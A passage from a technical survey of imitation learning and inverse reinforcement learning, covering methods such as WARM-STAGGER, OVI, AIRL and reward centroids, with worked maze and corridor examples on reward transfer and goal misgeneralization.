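Many projects already have demonstrations when they start to consider live labels. For this situation, Li and Zhang propose WARM-STAGGER, which first discards every policy that disagrees with the recordings and then runs STAGGER on the remaining ones. With M recorded episodes and N live labels, its gap is of the order of the smaller of

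R ln(B̃)/M and μT ln(B′)/N.

B′ is the number of policies that remain after the first step. B̃ is the number of policies one can build by taking each step's rule from a different member of the class. B̃ can be as large as B^T, so when the steps share one policy, the first bound can be up to T times weaker than ordinary cloning's. Li and Zhang suspect that a better proof would remove this factor of T.

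Combining offline demonstrations with live labels can do much better than using either alone. In one example, a car drives along a cliff edge and sometimes moves onto a safe slope. A wrong action at the edge is fatal, while a wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, where the car stays until it learns the right way out. The expert never enters the rest area, so a cloned policy has no example of how to leave it. STAGGER can query the expert in the rest area, but under its early policies the car keeps falling off the cliff before they learn much about the edge.

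WARM-STAGGER learns how to act on the edge from demonstrations and how to leave the rest area from a live label. Li and Zhang simulated this with 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states and 100 steps per episode. By their formula, 19 demonstrations are enough for a 95% chance of including every edge state. The expert then has to show the way out of the rest area, but doesn't have to record the right action in all 1,000 slope states. When WARM-STAGGER started with 3,200 recorded pairs, its return rose as soon as it began to explore the rest area. With only 200 pairs, it first had to learn more of the edge by trial and error.

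Li and Zhang tested WARM-STAGGER on the four control tasks with an eighth, a quarter or half of its labels taken from recordings. When live and recorded labels cost the same, it did about as well as STAGGER, and better on Ant. When live labels cost twice as much, it did better than both cloning and STAGGER on all four tasks with the right share of recordings. The best share varied, so a team would have to find it by testing.

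### How much the expert knows

*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), a review with its own experiments on planning problems, compares the benefit of DAgger across three experts, one that knew the future in full and two that planned without that knowledge. DAgger clearly lowered costs with the fully informed expert but gave only marginal improvements with the other two, whose demonstrations already covered most of the situations the learner would face. It still more than doubled the training time for one of those two.

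An expert who knows the future can avoid trouble that the learner will run into, so its demonstrations contain few examples of how to recover from it. Live labels can supply those examples.

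## When a reward or value function is easier to learn than a policy

The amount of expert data a learner needs also depends on what it has to learn. The bounds for behavior cloning and STAGGER grow with the logarithm of the number of policies in the learner's class. If the expert's goal is simpler than its behavior, learning the goal may take far less data.

A learner has a map of a maze with 1,000 cells and four moves in each, but doesn't know which cell is the goal. There are 1,000 possible goals and 4¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies, so identifying the goal takes about 10 bits of information, while identifying a policy takes 2,000. One recording that ends at the goal supplies the 10 bits, and the learner can then compute a good move for every cell, including cells the expert never entered. A clone that treats every cell separately needs an example from each one.

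*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference a *generation-verification gap*, because verifying good behavior is easier than generating it. Computer scientists expect such gaps in many problems. Ng and Russell made a similar case for IRL over behavioral cloning in 2000.

### Two routes from the same data

Swamy and colleagues looked for the gap in language models that summarize online posts. Their data were pairs of summaries, each with a person's choice of the better one. There are two ways to train a policy on such choices:

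- The direct route adjusts the policy itself, so that it gives preferred summaries a higher probability. The researchers used a standard method, direct preference optimization (DPO).
- The two-stage route first learns a reward that predicts the choices, then trains the policy through practice to write summaries that earn a high reward.

Both routes model the chance that a person prefers summary 1 to summary 2 as 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)), where r₁ and r₂ are the summaries' scores. If summary 1 scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. The two-stage route gets the scores from a separate reward model, while the direct route calculates them from the probability that the policy assigns to each whole summary.

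Practice adds no information about what people prefer, because the reward model was trained on the same choices. The researchers prove that the two routes produce the same policy in the ideal case where training finds the exact optimum and reward models and policies can express the same set of scores. The second stage then uses the exponential rule of maximum-entropy IRL to convert the reward into the policy that direct training would have found.

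But the two-stage method did clearly better in the experiments. The policy and the reward model started from the same network, learned from the same choices, and used nearly identical architectures. In the second stage, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new training pair for DPO. This stage improved even a policy that had already learned directly from the human choices.

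### Rival explanations

The researchers considered five other explanations for the difference:

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The policy's own summaries contain new information | Their labels come from a reward model that learned from the old data |
| Direct training lets the policy stray too far from the starting model | Both routes used the same penalty for straying |
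| Extra samples make the optimization easier | Practice on nearly three times as many posts barely helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Practice still improved the directly trained policy when all the data came from one model |
| Reward models generalize better to unfamiliar summaries | They do, but they are also better on familiar ones, which still needs explaining |

The evidence in the last row comes from comparing two ways to score summaries. One model gave each complete summary a single score. The other method added up the log-probabilities that a policy assigned to the individual words. With the same starting network and data, the single-score model predicted held-out human choices more accurately and was better at picking the best of many new summaries.

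Their explanation is that neural networks can learn simple functions from fewer examples than complex ones, even when the network is large. If a simple reward explains people's choices, the first stage tends to find one. The second stage searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas direct training has to search all policies. In the maze, this would mean comparing the routes to 1,000 possible goals instead of 4¹⁰⁰⁰ policies.

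If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as producing. The researchers tested this with two-word summaries, which require little planning, and the second stage raised the policy's win rate by about one point at most. When they used ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures how closely a summary's words follow a human reference, the second stage didn't help. Judging by ROUGE-L requires the reference summary, and a policy that had the reference could copy it.

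The first test is weaker evidence, because two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the ROUGE-L test, where another round of direct training still raised the score slightly. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. This suggests that judging summaries is simple, but it doesn't show that writing them requires a larger network.

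The two-stage route kept a lead of 10 to 12 percentage points as the fraction of human choices used shrank. If the explanation is right, the lead should vanish with unlimited data, but the experiments never used enough data to show this.

In the 2026 thesis, Swamy describes the two-stage route as a way to use more computation and less data. This depends on a model that learns simple functions from fewer examples. If the learner instead keeps a separate table entry for every state and action, the reward and the policy have the same number of entries, so learning the reward first does not reduce the data needed.

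### Learning from correct demonstrations

The summary experiments used preferences, but a similar result holds for demonstrations. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks with a single step, such as answering a question that has many correct answers. Each demonstration shows one correct answer. The learner has a class of |R| candidate rewards, one of which is the true reward, and assumes nothing about how the expert chooses among correct answers.

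Cloning can be impossible in this setting even when the task is trivial. If there are infinitely many questions and every answer to them is correct, the learner can match the expert's reward without any data, but it cannot learn from any number of demonstrations which answer the expert would give to a new question.

Maximizing likelihood can also select the wrong reward. Suppose 101 answers to a question are correct under the true reward and 100 are correct under an alternative, but only one answer is correct under both, and the expert always gives it. A learner that spreads its probability evenly over the answers it considers correct gives the expert's answer probability 1/100 under the alternative and 1/101 under the true reward. It therefore chooses the alternative, however many demonstrations it sees, and only 1% of its answers are correct.

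The algorithm that Joshi and colleagues propose keeps a weight for each candidate reward:

1. Give every candidate a weight of 1.
2. For each new question, add up the weights of the candidates that accept each answer, and give the answer with the highest total.
3. Look at the expert's answer and discard every candidate that rejects it.
4. Double the weight of every candidate that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the learner's. Then go on to the next question.

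The doubling limits the learner's mistakes even though the learner never finds out whether its own answer was correct. The learner's answer in step 2 had at least as much weight as the expert's, so step 3 removes at least as much weight as step 4 adds, and the total never rises above |R|. The true reward is never discarded, and its weight doubles with each mistake, reaching 2^M after M mistakes. Since this can't exceed the total, M is at most log₂|R|. With 1,000 candidates, the learner makes at most nine mistakes on any number of questions. A simple majority vote without the doubling can make a number of mistakes proportional to |R|.

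The learner answers each future question with a policy picked at random from those this process produced. With m demonstrations from an expert who is always correct, the error is of order log|R|/m. A softer version of the update handles experts who make mistakes, but the error then generally shrinks as 1/√m.

When the expert is optimal, assuming a small class of rewards is weaker than assuming a small class of policies. Any class of policies can be converted into a class of rewards that is no larger, by giving each policy a reward under which the policy's possible answers are correct. Converting rewards into policies can produce a much larger class. With ten questions and three correct answers to each, 7¹⁰ (about 282 million) policies that choose evenly among some or all of the correct answers to each question are optimal under a single reward.

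### With two steps, knowing the reward is not enough

In tasks with more than one step, the learner also has to know where its actions lead. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* proves that learning this can require a lot of data, even when the task has only two steps and the learner knows the reward exactly.

For example, suppose each drive starts at one of 1,000 equally likely junctions. Two roads leave each junction, and only one leads to the destination. The learner knows that reaching the destination earns a reward of 1, but not which road to take. On each drive, it can ask the expert for the right road, or take one and see where it leads. If it guesses at junctions it hasn't seen, it has to learn about 80% of them to reduce its gap to 0.1, which takes about 1,600 drives.

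In general, the number of drives must be at least of order S/ε in the worst case, where S is the number of states and ε is the target gap. The learner therefore needs many rollouts or many expert queries, but not necessarily both. In the example, the learner could try the roads itself and need no labels. GAIL and IRL similarly replace expert data with practice.

This result is consistent with the one-step result. When actions have predictable effects, Joshi and colleagues can treat a whole sequence of actions as a single answer. But each candidate reward must then specify which road works at every junction. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such candidates, and the base-2 logarithm of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is 1,000, so both bounds give the same amount of data.

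The summary experiments don't contradict the lower bound either. When a language model writes a summary, the effect of each action is known in advance, because choosing a word adds it to the text. The model is therefore like the learner with a map of the maze.

### OVI: learning a value function with live queries

Unlike the reward, the expert's value function, Q^πE, takes account of what happens after each action, so it shows which road leads to the destination. It can still be simpler than the expert's policy, because it doesn't include how the expert chooses between actions with the same return. For example, a driver might choose between two equally good lanes according to the color of the car ahead. A cloned policy has to learn this habit, but the value function is the same for both lanes.

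The algorithm OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation Learning) assumes only that the learner's class of value functions contains Q^πE. It builds on the game that matches value moments on the learner's states, and it learns the policy one time step at a time:

1. For time step t, run the policies already learned for the earlier time steps. Ask the expert what it would do in the states this reaches.
2. Start with a policy that chooses every action equally often.
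3. Find the value function in the class that gives the expert's actions the largest average lead over the learner's.
4. Multiply the probability of each action by e^(ηQ), where Q is its value under that function and η is a step size. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat items 3 and 4 K times and use the average of the K policies at time step t. Then move on to t + 1.

Say two roads have a value of 1, a third has a value of 0, and η is 1. One update changes the probabilities from one third each to 42%, 42% and 16%. After five updates with the same values, the bad road has a probability of about 0.3%. The expert's preference between the two good roads doesn't affect these results.

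Working in this order keeps the states at time step t fixed while the learner improves its policy for t, because those states depend only on the earlier policies. The updates keep reducing the largest lead the algorithm finds. As in the other moment-matching games, that lead bounds the imitation gap if the class contains the true function.

OVI combines a learned value function with expert queries, so a team can both use live corrections and learn what makes behavior good. Unlike AggreVaTe, it never observes the true reward.

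The bound on the number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of value functions, but quickly with the horizon. For a horizon of T = 10, a total reward of at most 1 and a target gap of 0.1, it is about a billion queries, ignoring constants and logarithms. A variant called OVI+ reuses the expert's labels in every update, which lowers the bound to about 100,000 queries, but the bound on rollouts is still a billion.

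### Why recordings alone are not enough

The same assumption about value functions isn't enough without live queries. In a modified version of the junction example, one road from each junction leads to town A and the other to town B. In A, any action earns the reward. In B, only one turn, left or right, earns it, and the correct turn is always the same. The expert knows which way to turn, so both roads have the same value, but it always drives to A.

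Only two value functions are possible here, one for each turn in B. But recordings never show what to do in B, and they show the road to A only for the junctions they include. At any other junction, the learner has a 50% chance of driving to B and then a 50% chance of turning the wrong way, so it loses an average of 0.25. To avoid this, it needs recordings from nearly all of the 1,000 junctions. With a live expert, one query in B solves the problem at every junction.

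Learners that derive their policy only from value functions do even worse. Both roads have the same value, so such a learner chooses them equally often, even at junctions that appear in the recordings. It loses 0.25 with a single junction and unlimited recordings, while behavior cloning would copy the road to A and lose nothing.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* summarizes what a learner can achieve when its class contains the true reward, the expert's value function or the expert's policy. "Yes" means the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with T, 1/ε and the logarithm of the class size. For OVI, the amount also depends on the logarithm of the number of actions.

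| Available data | Reward in the class | Value function in the class | Policy in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | No | No | Yes, with behavior cloning |
| Rollouts and expert queries | No | Yes, with OVI | Yes, with DAgger |

The table's entries apply to tasks with at least two steps and describe the worst case. If the expert is optimal and its recordings cover the relevant states well enough, a value-based method can succeed without queries, but the researchers don't think such coverage is easy to get. The table leaves out GAIL's combination of recordings and many rollouts. The "No" for rewards in the second row applies when both rollouts and queries are limited, so it doesn't rule out learning a reward from a few recordings and many rollouts.

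### Can a value function be simpler than a policy?

Swamy and colleagues argue that learning a value function is as hard as learning a policy, but their argument is about the *soft* value function of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, so it does not contradict the case for OVI. The soft value function determines the policy completely, because the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its value. If an expert always takes the left of two equally good roads, the soft value function has to rate the left road higher. The ordinary value function rates both roads equally, so it can be the same for experts with different habits.

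An ordinary value function can be much more complex than the reward, though, because it also describes how the environment works. In the first junction example, the value function has to specify the correct road at each of the 1,000 junctions, while the reward only identifies the destination.

As in the one-step case, when the expert is optimal, a team can build a suitable class from a class of policies by giving a high value to every action a policy might take. This can fail when the expert is imperfect. Suppose the expert chooses the right one of two actions 90% of the time. A class that only marks which actions the expert might take gives both actions the same value, so the learner chooses them equally often. Over 100 steps, the learner chooses correctly about 50 times, compared with about 90 for the expert, and more queries don't help.

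Value functions can also make the computation easier. The one-step algorithm searches over complete answers, and with 50,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens. OVI chooses one token at a time, so it makes 100 choices with 50,000 options each. But its model has to evaluate partial answers as well as complete ones, and OVI needs a teacher to query.

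### Small learners and a larger expert

The OVI researchers tested whether a value function is easier to represent than a policy when the learner is small. In four simulated control tasks, the expert was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. The learners also had two hidden layers, each with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 units. On CartPole, which has four inputs and two actions, the largest network has about 4,600 parameters and the smallest has 22.

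The researchers compared OVI with behavior cloning, DAgger and SPOIL, a value-based method that uses only recordings. The methods that don't query the expert received 10 expert trajectories, and the others had 10 rounds in which the expert labeled the learner's trajectories. The results are averages over 50 random seeds.

At a width of 64, behavior cloning and DAgger performed well on all four tasks. Their performance fell as the learner shrank, while OVI did best across the range of sizes and still performed well at a width of 2. SPOIL generally deteriorated faster than OVI, especially on CartPole and Acrobot. Its theory requires a class that contains the value function of every policy it generates during training, a much stronger condition than OVI's.

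DAgger also uses live labels, so the labels alone can't explain why OVI outperforms it. A separate test supports the idea that OVI benefits from ignoring the expert's arbitrary choices. The test used an artificial environment with exponentially many optimal policies, any of which the expert might follow. OVI's imitation gap shrank much faster than DAgger's, even though OVI's trajectories never became more like the expert's.

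The control experiments used a version of OVI with one policy for all time steps, which the proof doesn't cover. They also left out GAIL and other methods that learn a reward through practice, so they don't show whether a small learner with plenty of rollouts needs live labels.

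## Using a learned reward in a changed environment

A learner that has learned the goal of a maze can use it again if someone moves the walls. The goal stays where it was, so the learner can compute a new route from a new map, while a cloned policy repeats the old turns. Ng and Russell (2000) make the point more generally in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calling the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

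That claim is about the expert's true reward. But a policy can be optimal under many rewards, and Ng and Russell also characterize the full set. If IRL returns the wrong reward from that set, the learner may do no better in the new maze than a cloned policy would.

### How badly copied policies transfer

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) measured how policies perform when their surroundings change. A simulated robot with a gripper pushes colored blocks around a small workspace in eight tasks, such as lining the blocks up or sorting them by color. All demonstrations of a task start from one fixed arrangement, and each test changes one aspect of it. The policies learned from 10 demonstrations per task. A score of 0 is equivalent to doing nothing, and 1 is perfect.

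| Change at test time | Behavior cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shapes of the blocks | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Colors of the blocks | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Positions of the robot, blocks and goal regions | 0.14 | 0.22 |

In one task, the robot drove the same forward arc wherever it started. In others, it froze when a block had an unfamiliar color. A camera view that moved with the robot raised the clone's score on new layouts from 0.04 to 0.14, still very low. Training on all eight tasks at once mostly didn't help, and it lowered GAIL's score on the unchanged arrangement to 0.37.

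These scores support the claim that policies transfer badly. Toyer and colleagues tested finished policies and did not train new ones on a learned reward in the changed workspace, so the scores don't show whether rewards transfer well.

### Two rewards that differ after a wall moves

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a large family of rewards that lead to the same behavior. Take any function Φ of the state, called a *potential*, and add its change at each step to the reward:

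r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count in full. Adding these terms is called *reward shaping*. With γ = 1, the added terms cancel over an episode except for the first and last potentials, so the total reward of every route from the start to the goal changes by the same amount, and the best route remains the same.

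Consider a maze with a start cell, a goal, and two cells between them, L and R. In training, L opens onto the goal, but a wall blocks the way from R to the goal. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. Let Φ be minus the number of steps to the goal in the training maze, so Φ is 0 at the goal, −1 at L, −2 at the start and −3 at R.

| Cell and move | Next cell in training | True reward | Shaped reward |
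|---|---|---|---|
| Start, left | L | −1 | 0 |
| Start, right | R | −1 | −2 |
| L, forward | Goal | −1 | 0 |
| L, back | Start | −1 | −2 |
| R, forward | R (wall) | −1 | −1 |
| R, back | Start | −1 | 0 |

In the original maze, the best plan under both rewards is to go left and then forward, so no recording from that maze could have ruled out the shaped reward. Now suppose someone moves the wall from R to L. Under the true reward, the best plan is now to go right and then forward, for a total of −2. But if the learner has stored the shaped reward as one number per cell and move, as in the table, going left still earns 0, as does every push against the new wall, while the correct route earns −3. An agent trained on this reward therefore pushes against the wall until time runs out.

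The problem arises because the reward encodes the old map. If the learner computed the shaping from the cell it actually reached, each push against the wall would earn −1, and the route through R would earn 0 in total. A reward that depends only on the state and action can't be corrected this way.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a more extreme example. In maximum-entropy IRL, log π_E(a | s) is a valid reward, so an IRL method could simply return the log-probabilities of a cloned policy as its reward. This is harmless while the environment and the discount factor stay the same, because every reward in the shaping family then gives the same difference in value between any two policies, but it matters once either one changes.

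The paper's method finds a unique reward by fixing part of it in advance, for example by setting the reward for doing nothing to 0 in every state. This is an assumption about the task that the recordings can't confirm. If doing nothing should have a negative reward in some states, the learned reward may still transfer badly.

### AIRL and rewards that depend only on the state

GAIL isn't designed to leave a reusable reward, because its final reward doesn't favor any action. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed AIRL to keep the information that GAIL loses. Its discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the expert, using a fixed formula:

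D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

When the learner matches the expert, D is ½ and exp(f) equals π(a | s). An action that both choose 80% of the time then has an f of −0.22, while one they choose 20% of the time has an f of −1.61. So f reflects the expert's preferences, but it is just the log-policy. AIRL therefore splits f in two, so that the function h can absorb the shaping and g, which depends only on the current state, is left as the reward. After training, engineers keep g and train a new policy on it in the new environment.

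Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, actions have predictable results, and all states are *linked*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. In the small maze, the start leads to L or R, R leads to itself or the start, and L leads to the start or the goal, so all four cells are linked.

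The third condition fails on a chessboard where every move takes the agent to a square of the opposite color. A learned reward could then include a bonus on every black square and a penalty on every white one without changing the agent's behavior. If the new environment allowed waiting, the agent might stay on a black square to collect the bonus. Letting the agent wait during training would fix this.

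One drawback of restricting the reward to states is that it can't directly penalize fuel use or effort. On an unchanged HalfCheetah task, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with a reward that could also depend on the action. The expert scored 1,811.

Fu and colleagues tested transfer in two simulated control tasks. In the first, an agent had to go around a wall, passing it on the left in training and on the right in the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward led the agent to the goal consistently. In the second, they shrank and disabled two legs of a four-legged robot, which then had to learn a new way to move. Over five runs, policies trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130 on average, compared with 316 for policies trained on the true reward. The policy GAIL had learned on the original robot scored −59.

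GAIL's policy got no training after the change, so the comparison with GAIL does not isolate the benefit of the learned reward. AIRL with action-dependent rewards is a better control because its policy was retrained in the altered maze. Its reward still favored the old route, which the wall now blocked. Restricting the reward to states therefore made a difference, although on the damaged robot the learned reward led to less than half the score achieved with the true reward.

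A learned reward can also be high near the demonstrations and uninformative elsewhere, a weakness that *BC-IRL* (2023) addresses. Maximum-entropy IRL raises the reward around the demonstrations. BC-IRL instead trains a policy on the current reward, checks how well that policy matches the demonstrations, and adjusts the reward to improve the match. In difficult generalization tests, it had more than twice the success rate of earlier IRL methods. But a policy trained with the log-policy as its reward would also match the demonstrations, so matching alone can't identify the right reward. The improvement has to come from which of the matching rewards the training tends to find.

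### Demonstrations from several environments

If the expert also demonstrates the small maze after the wall has moved, it goes to the right, so the learner can rule out the shaped reward in the table. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) explains with a general framework why combining behavior from several tasks reduces ambiguity about the reward.

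In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) cite earlier proofs that two sufficiently different environments can be enough, and ask which environments the expert should demonstrate in. Their bound on the loss in a new environment has two terms. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from parts of the reward that affect behavior in the new environment but not in any training environment, so more demonstrations from the training environments don't reduce it.

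Their algorithm first has the expert demonstrate in each available environment. It then estimates how much another demonstration in each environment would reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward, and requests one in the environment with the largest estimated reduction.

They tested it on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations, either from one environment or from a set of ten. Rewards transferred about equally poorly between any two environments in an evenly diverse set, but well between some pairs and badly between others in an unevenly diverse set. The table shows the worst loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100.

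| Method | Training environments | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active IRL, without the first phase | Chosen by the algorithm | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| IRL | All ten in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| RIME, one policy for all environments | Several | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Behavior cloning | One | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL | One | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| GAIL | One | 26.6 | 96.1 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, IRL did worse than behavior cloning, even though only IRL could compute a new policy for each test environment. A learned reward therefore does not always transfer better than a policy. GAIL did worst of all when the researchers reused its reward, as its design would suggest.

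In the evenly diverse set, the variety of environments mattered more than the choice between a reward and a policy. Using several environments reduced IRL's loss by 15 points, and RIME, which learns only a policy, came within two points of IRL. In the unevenly diverse set, RIME did worse than a policy cloned from a single environment, and IRL gained most from well-chosen environments.

The researchers also generated sets of 100 small mazes with three goals of unknown value. Active selection without the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking turns did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert in this model moves at random when every cell it can reach is worth the same, so its random movement shows that the ordinary cells all have the same reward.

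This approach needs an expert who can demonstrate on request, so old recordings aren't enough. The experiments used small environments with known dynamics and an expert who behaved exactly as the algorithm assumed. If the model of the expert is wrong, the bounds include an extra error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal.

### Choosing a reward when nothing more is known

A team may have recordings from only one environment and no grounds for restricting the reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide the existing ways of choosing a reward into three groups. Some methods pick any reward that fits the recordings, though it may not be the right one. Others plan for the worst reward that fits, which may be too cautious and is hard to compute. The third group minimizes the average loss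 over all the rewards that fit.

Lazzati and Metelli take the average. A policy's return under the average of two rewards equals the average of its returns under each, so the policy with the lowest average loss is the best policy for the average reward, or *centroid*. The learner therefore plans for only one reward.

The result depends on how much weight each reward gets. Equal weight for all rewards between −1 and 1 looks neutral, but it makes some expert policies more likely than others before any data arrive. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the values and advantages that a reward can produce in the training environment. Every deterministic policy then has the same total weight, and the centroid has a simple formula. For an optimal, deterministic expert, up to scaling, it is

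- 1 for the expert's action in a state the expert visited
- 0 for any other action in such a state
- 1 divided by the number of actions in a state the expert never visited, in the version that learns from recordings.

This needs only a list of the states and actions in the recordings. If the expert visits 50 states, each in at least 10% of episodes, then 70 recordings that are long enough will include all 50 states with 95% confidence.

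In the small maze, though, the centroid gives a reward of 1 for going left from the start and 1 for going forward from L. After the wall moves, the agent again goes left and pushes against the wall, collecting 1 at every step. Lazzati and Metelli saw similar behavior on a 10 by 10 grid where they reversed the effect of every arrow command. Under the policy from their method, the agent tried to replay the expert's commands, even though these now moved it the opposite way. That would be right only if the expert cared about the commands rather than the destination.

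For a maximum-entropy expert who can visit every state, the centroid is log π_E(a | s), the same reward that made IRL equivalent to cloning. A learner that averages over all the rewards consistent with the recordings therefore ends up copying the expert's actions. To do better, it needs extra information about the reward, such as a demonstration in another environment or a justified restriction on the reward's form.

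### The coin at the end of the corridor

Suppose an expert walks down a corridor of ten cells and picks up a coin in the last one. The reward might be for getting the coin or for reaching the end. If these two features have weights w_coin and w_end, the total reward in every recording is w_coin + w_end, so the weights could be (1, 0), (0, 1) or anything in between. All of these weights satisfy feature matching equally well.

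Now suppose someone moves the coin to an alcove beside the fourth cell. A learner with the weights (0, 1) walks past it to the end, which is optimal under its own reward. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a learner keeps its skills in a new situation but applies them to the wrong goal. Restricting the reward to states wouldn't prevent it, because having the coin and being at the end are both facts about the state. Varying the corridor's length wouldn't help either if the coin was always at the end.

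Asking the expert once at the fourth cell can distinguish between the two goals. Suppose both are equally likely at first, a detour wastes time if only reaching the end matters, and the expert gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. If the expert says to turn into the alcove, the probability of "get the coin" rises from 50% to 95%. A second, independent answer that agrees raises it to 99.7%. The expert might still want both, but its route after picking up the coin could rule that out.

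DAgger can collect this label only if a rollout reaches that situation. The learner can't move the coin, so if the coin is at the end of every training corridor, the labels from further rounds will never include this one. Even if the coin is elsewhere in a few corridors, the rollouts may miss them, and a gate that relies on the learner's uncertainty won't trigger if the learner is confident.

As Toyer and colleagues point out, a learner with only fixed demonstrations cannot ask what an ambiguous one meant. To look for such ambiguities before deployment, a team can fit several rewards to the same recordings, train a policy on each reward in altered corridors, and ask the expert wherever the policies disagree.

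The correction is also more useful to a learner that is choosing between rewards. A policy trained on the label has seen an example from only one alcove and may need more examples before it looks for coins elsewhere. A learner that considers only the two goals can use the correction to choose between them, then apply that choice in every corridor.

### Planning or practicing in the new environment

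An agent with the correct reward needs no new labels in a new maze, but it still has to find the route. It can plan one if it has a map. Otherwise it needs practice, as the damaged four-legged robot did. If practice is dangerous and no accurate simulator exists, a few expert corrections in the new maze may be more useful than the correct reward.

A learner can sometimes use records of other people's actions and their results instead of practicing. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. The learner had 2,500 expert episodes from the original simulator and 25,000 episodes from an altered one, where the treatment decisions didn't have to come from an expert.

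The usual approach learns the reward first and then treats it as exact when planning for the altered simulator, so errors in the first stage carry over into the second. Hao and colleagues fit the reward and the new values together, which removes the direct effect of one of these errors. In one setting, this reduced the mean squared error of the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The policy barely improved: its shortfall from the best possible policy fell from 0.171 to 0.168. The joint method therefore estimates how well treatment will go much more accurately than the simpler method, but chooses treatments only slightly better.

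## Checking what each method assumes about the expert

DAgger can copy an expert whose choices fit no simple goal, but it needs the expert to give good answers in states they would normally avoid. Reward-recovering IRL doesn't need answers in those states, but it depends on a correct model of how the expert chooses. A team can check these assumptions, along with three others about alternative good actions, hidden information and lasting noise, before committing to either method.

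### Good answers in unfamiliar states

A driver who has never skidded may give excellent demonstrations but useless advice about skids. GAIL and IRL use only the demonstrations, so the bad advice doesn't affect them, but DAgger trains on it. If the driver can't recover from a skid, μ is large, and a learner that copies every label correctly won't recover either.

Developers of language models, for example, sometimes give a teacher model the solution to a problem and train a student model on the teacher's word-by-word predictions for the student's own attempt. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested such a teacher on the opening parts of failed attempts. The teacher reached a correct answer from 77% of them, compared with 37% for the student. The teacher's rate fell to 32% when an unrelated text replaced the solution, so the solution helped,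 but even with it the teacher failed in almost a quarter of cases.

*Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) found that these teachers become less reliable as attempts get longer. Showing the teacher the full solution instead of part of it helped most at 256 to 512 tokens, but beyond that it became a disadvantage of up to 9.1%. One explanation is that the student's text gradually departs from the solution while the teacher keeps following the solution. If so, the labels are worst where the student's errors have had the most time to compound.

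The check is to let the expert take over from a sample of states in the learner's rollouts and count how often it recovers.

A competent expert's labels can still be too easy to copy, as in the earlier cliff example. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) describes a learner that immediately leaves a race track and then agrees perfectly with the expert driver. It makes only one error in 100 steps, so DAgger would choose it over a policy that stays on the track but disagrees with the driver on two steps. This problem shows up as a low loss on the learner's own states combined with terrible driving.

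### How the expert's choices relate to its goal

DAgger and GAIL don't need an optimal expert, because they are designed only to match the expert they have. If the expert is a driver who brakes too late, a learner that copies the driver well will also brake too late.

Whether a method can credit the learner for improving on the expert depends on which candidate rewards the designer allows. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe IRL as minimizing the learner's shortfall from the expert under the candidate reward that makes the shortfall largest. Suppose the expert spends one step per drive on the shoulder and the learner spends none. If one candidate subtracts 1 for each step on the shoulder and another adds 1, the worst case is the one that adds 1, and the learner falls short by 1. If the designer allows only the candidate that subtracts 1, the learner is ahead by 1.

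Methods that recover a reward also need a *behavioral model*, a rule that links rewards to choices. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common:

- *Optimality*: the expert always takes an action with the highest value.
- *Boltzmann rationality*: the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is its value and β measures how reliably the expert picks better actions.
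- *Causal entropy maximization*: the expert trades reward against randomness, as in maximum-entropy IRL.

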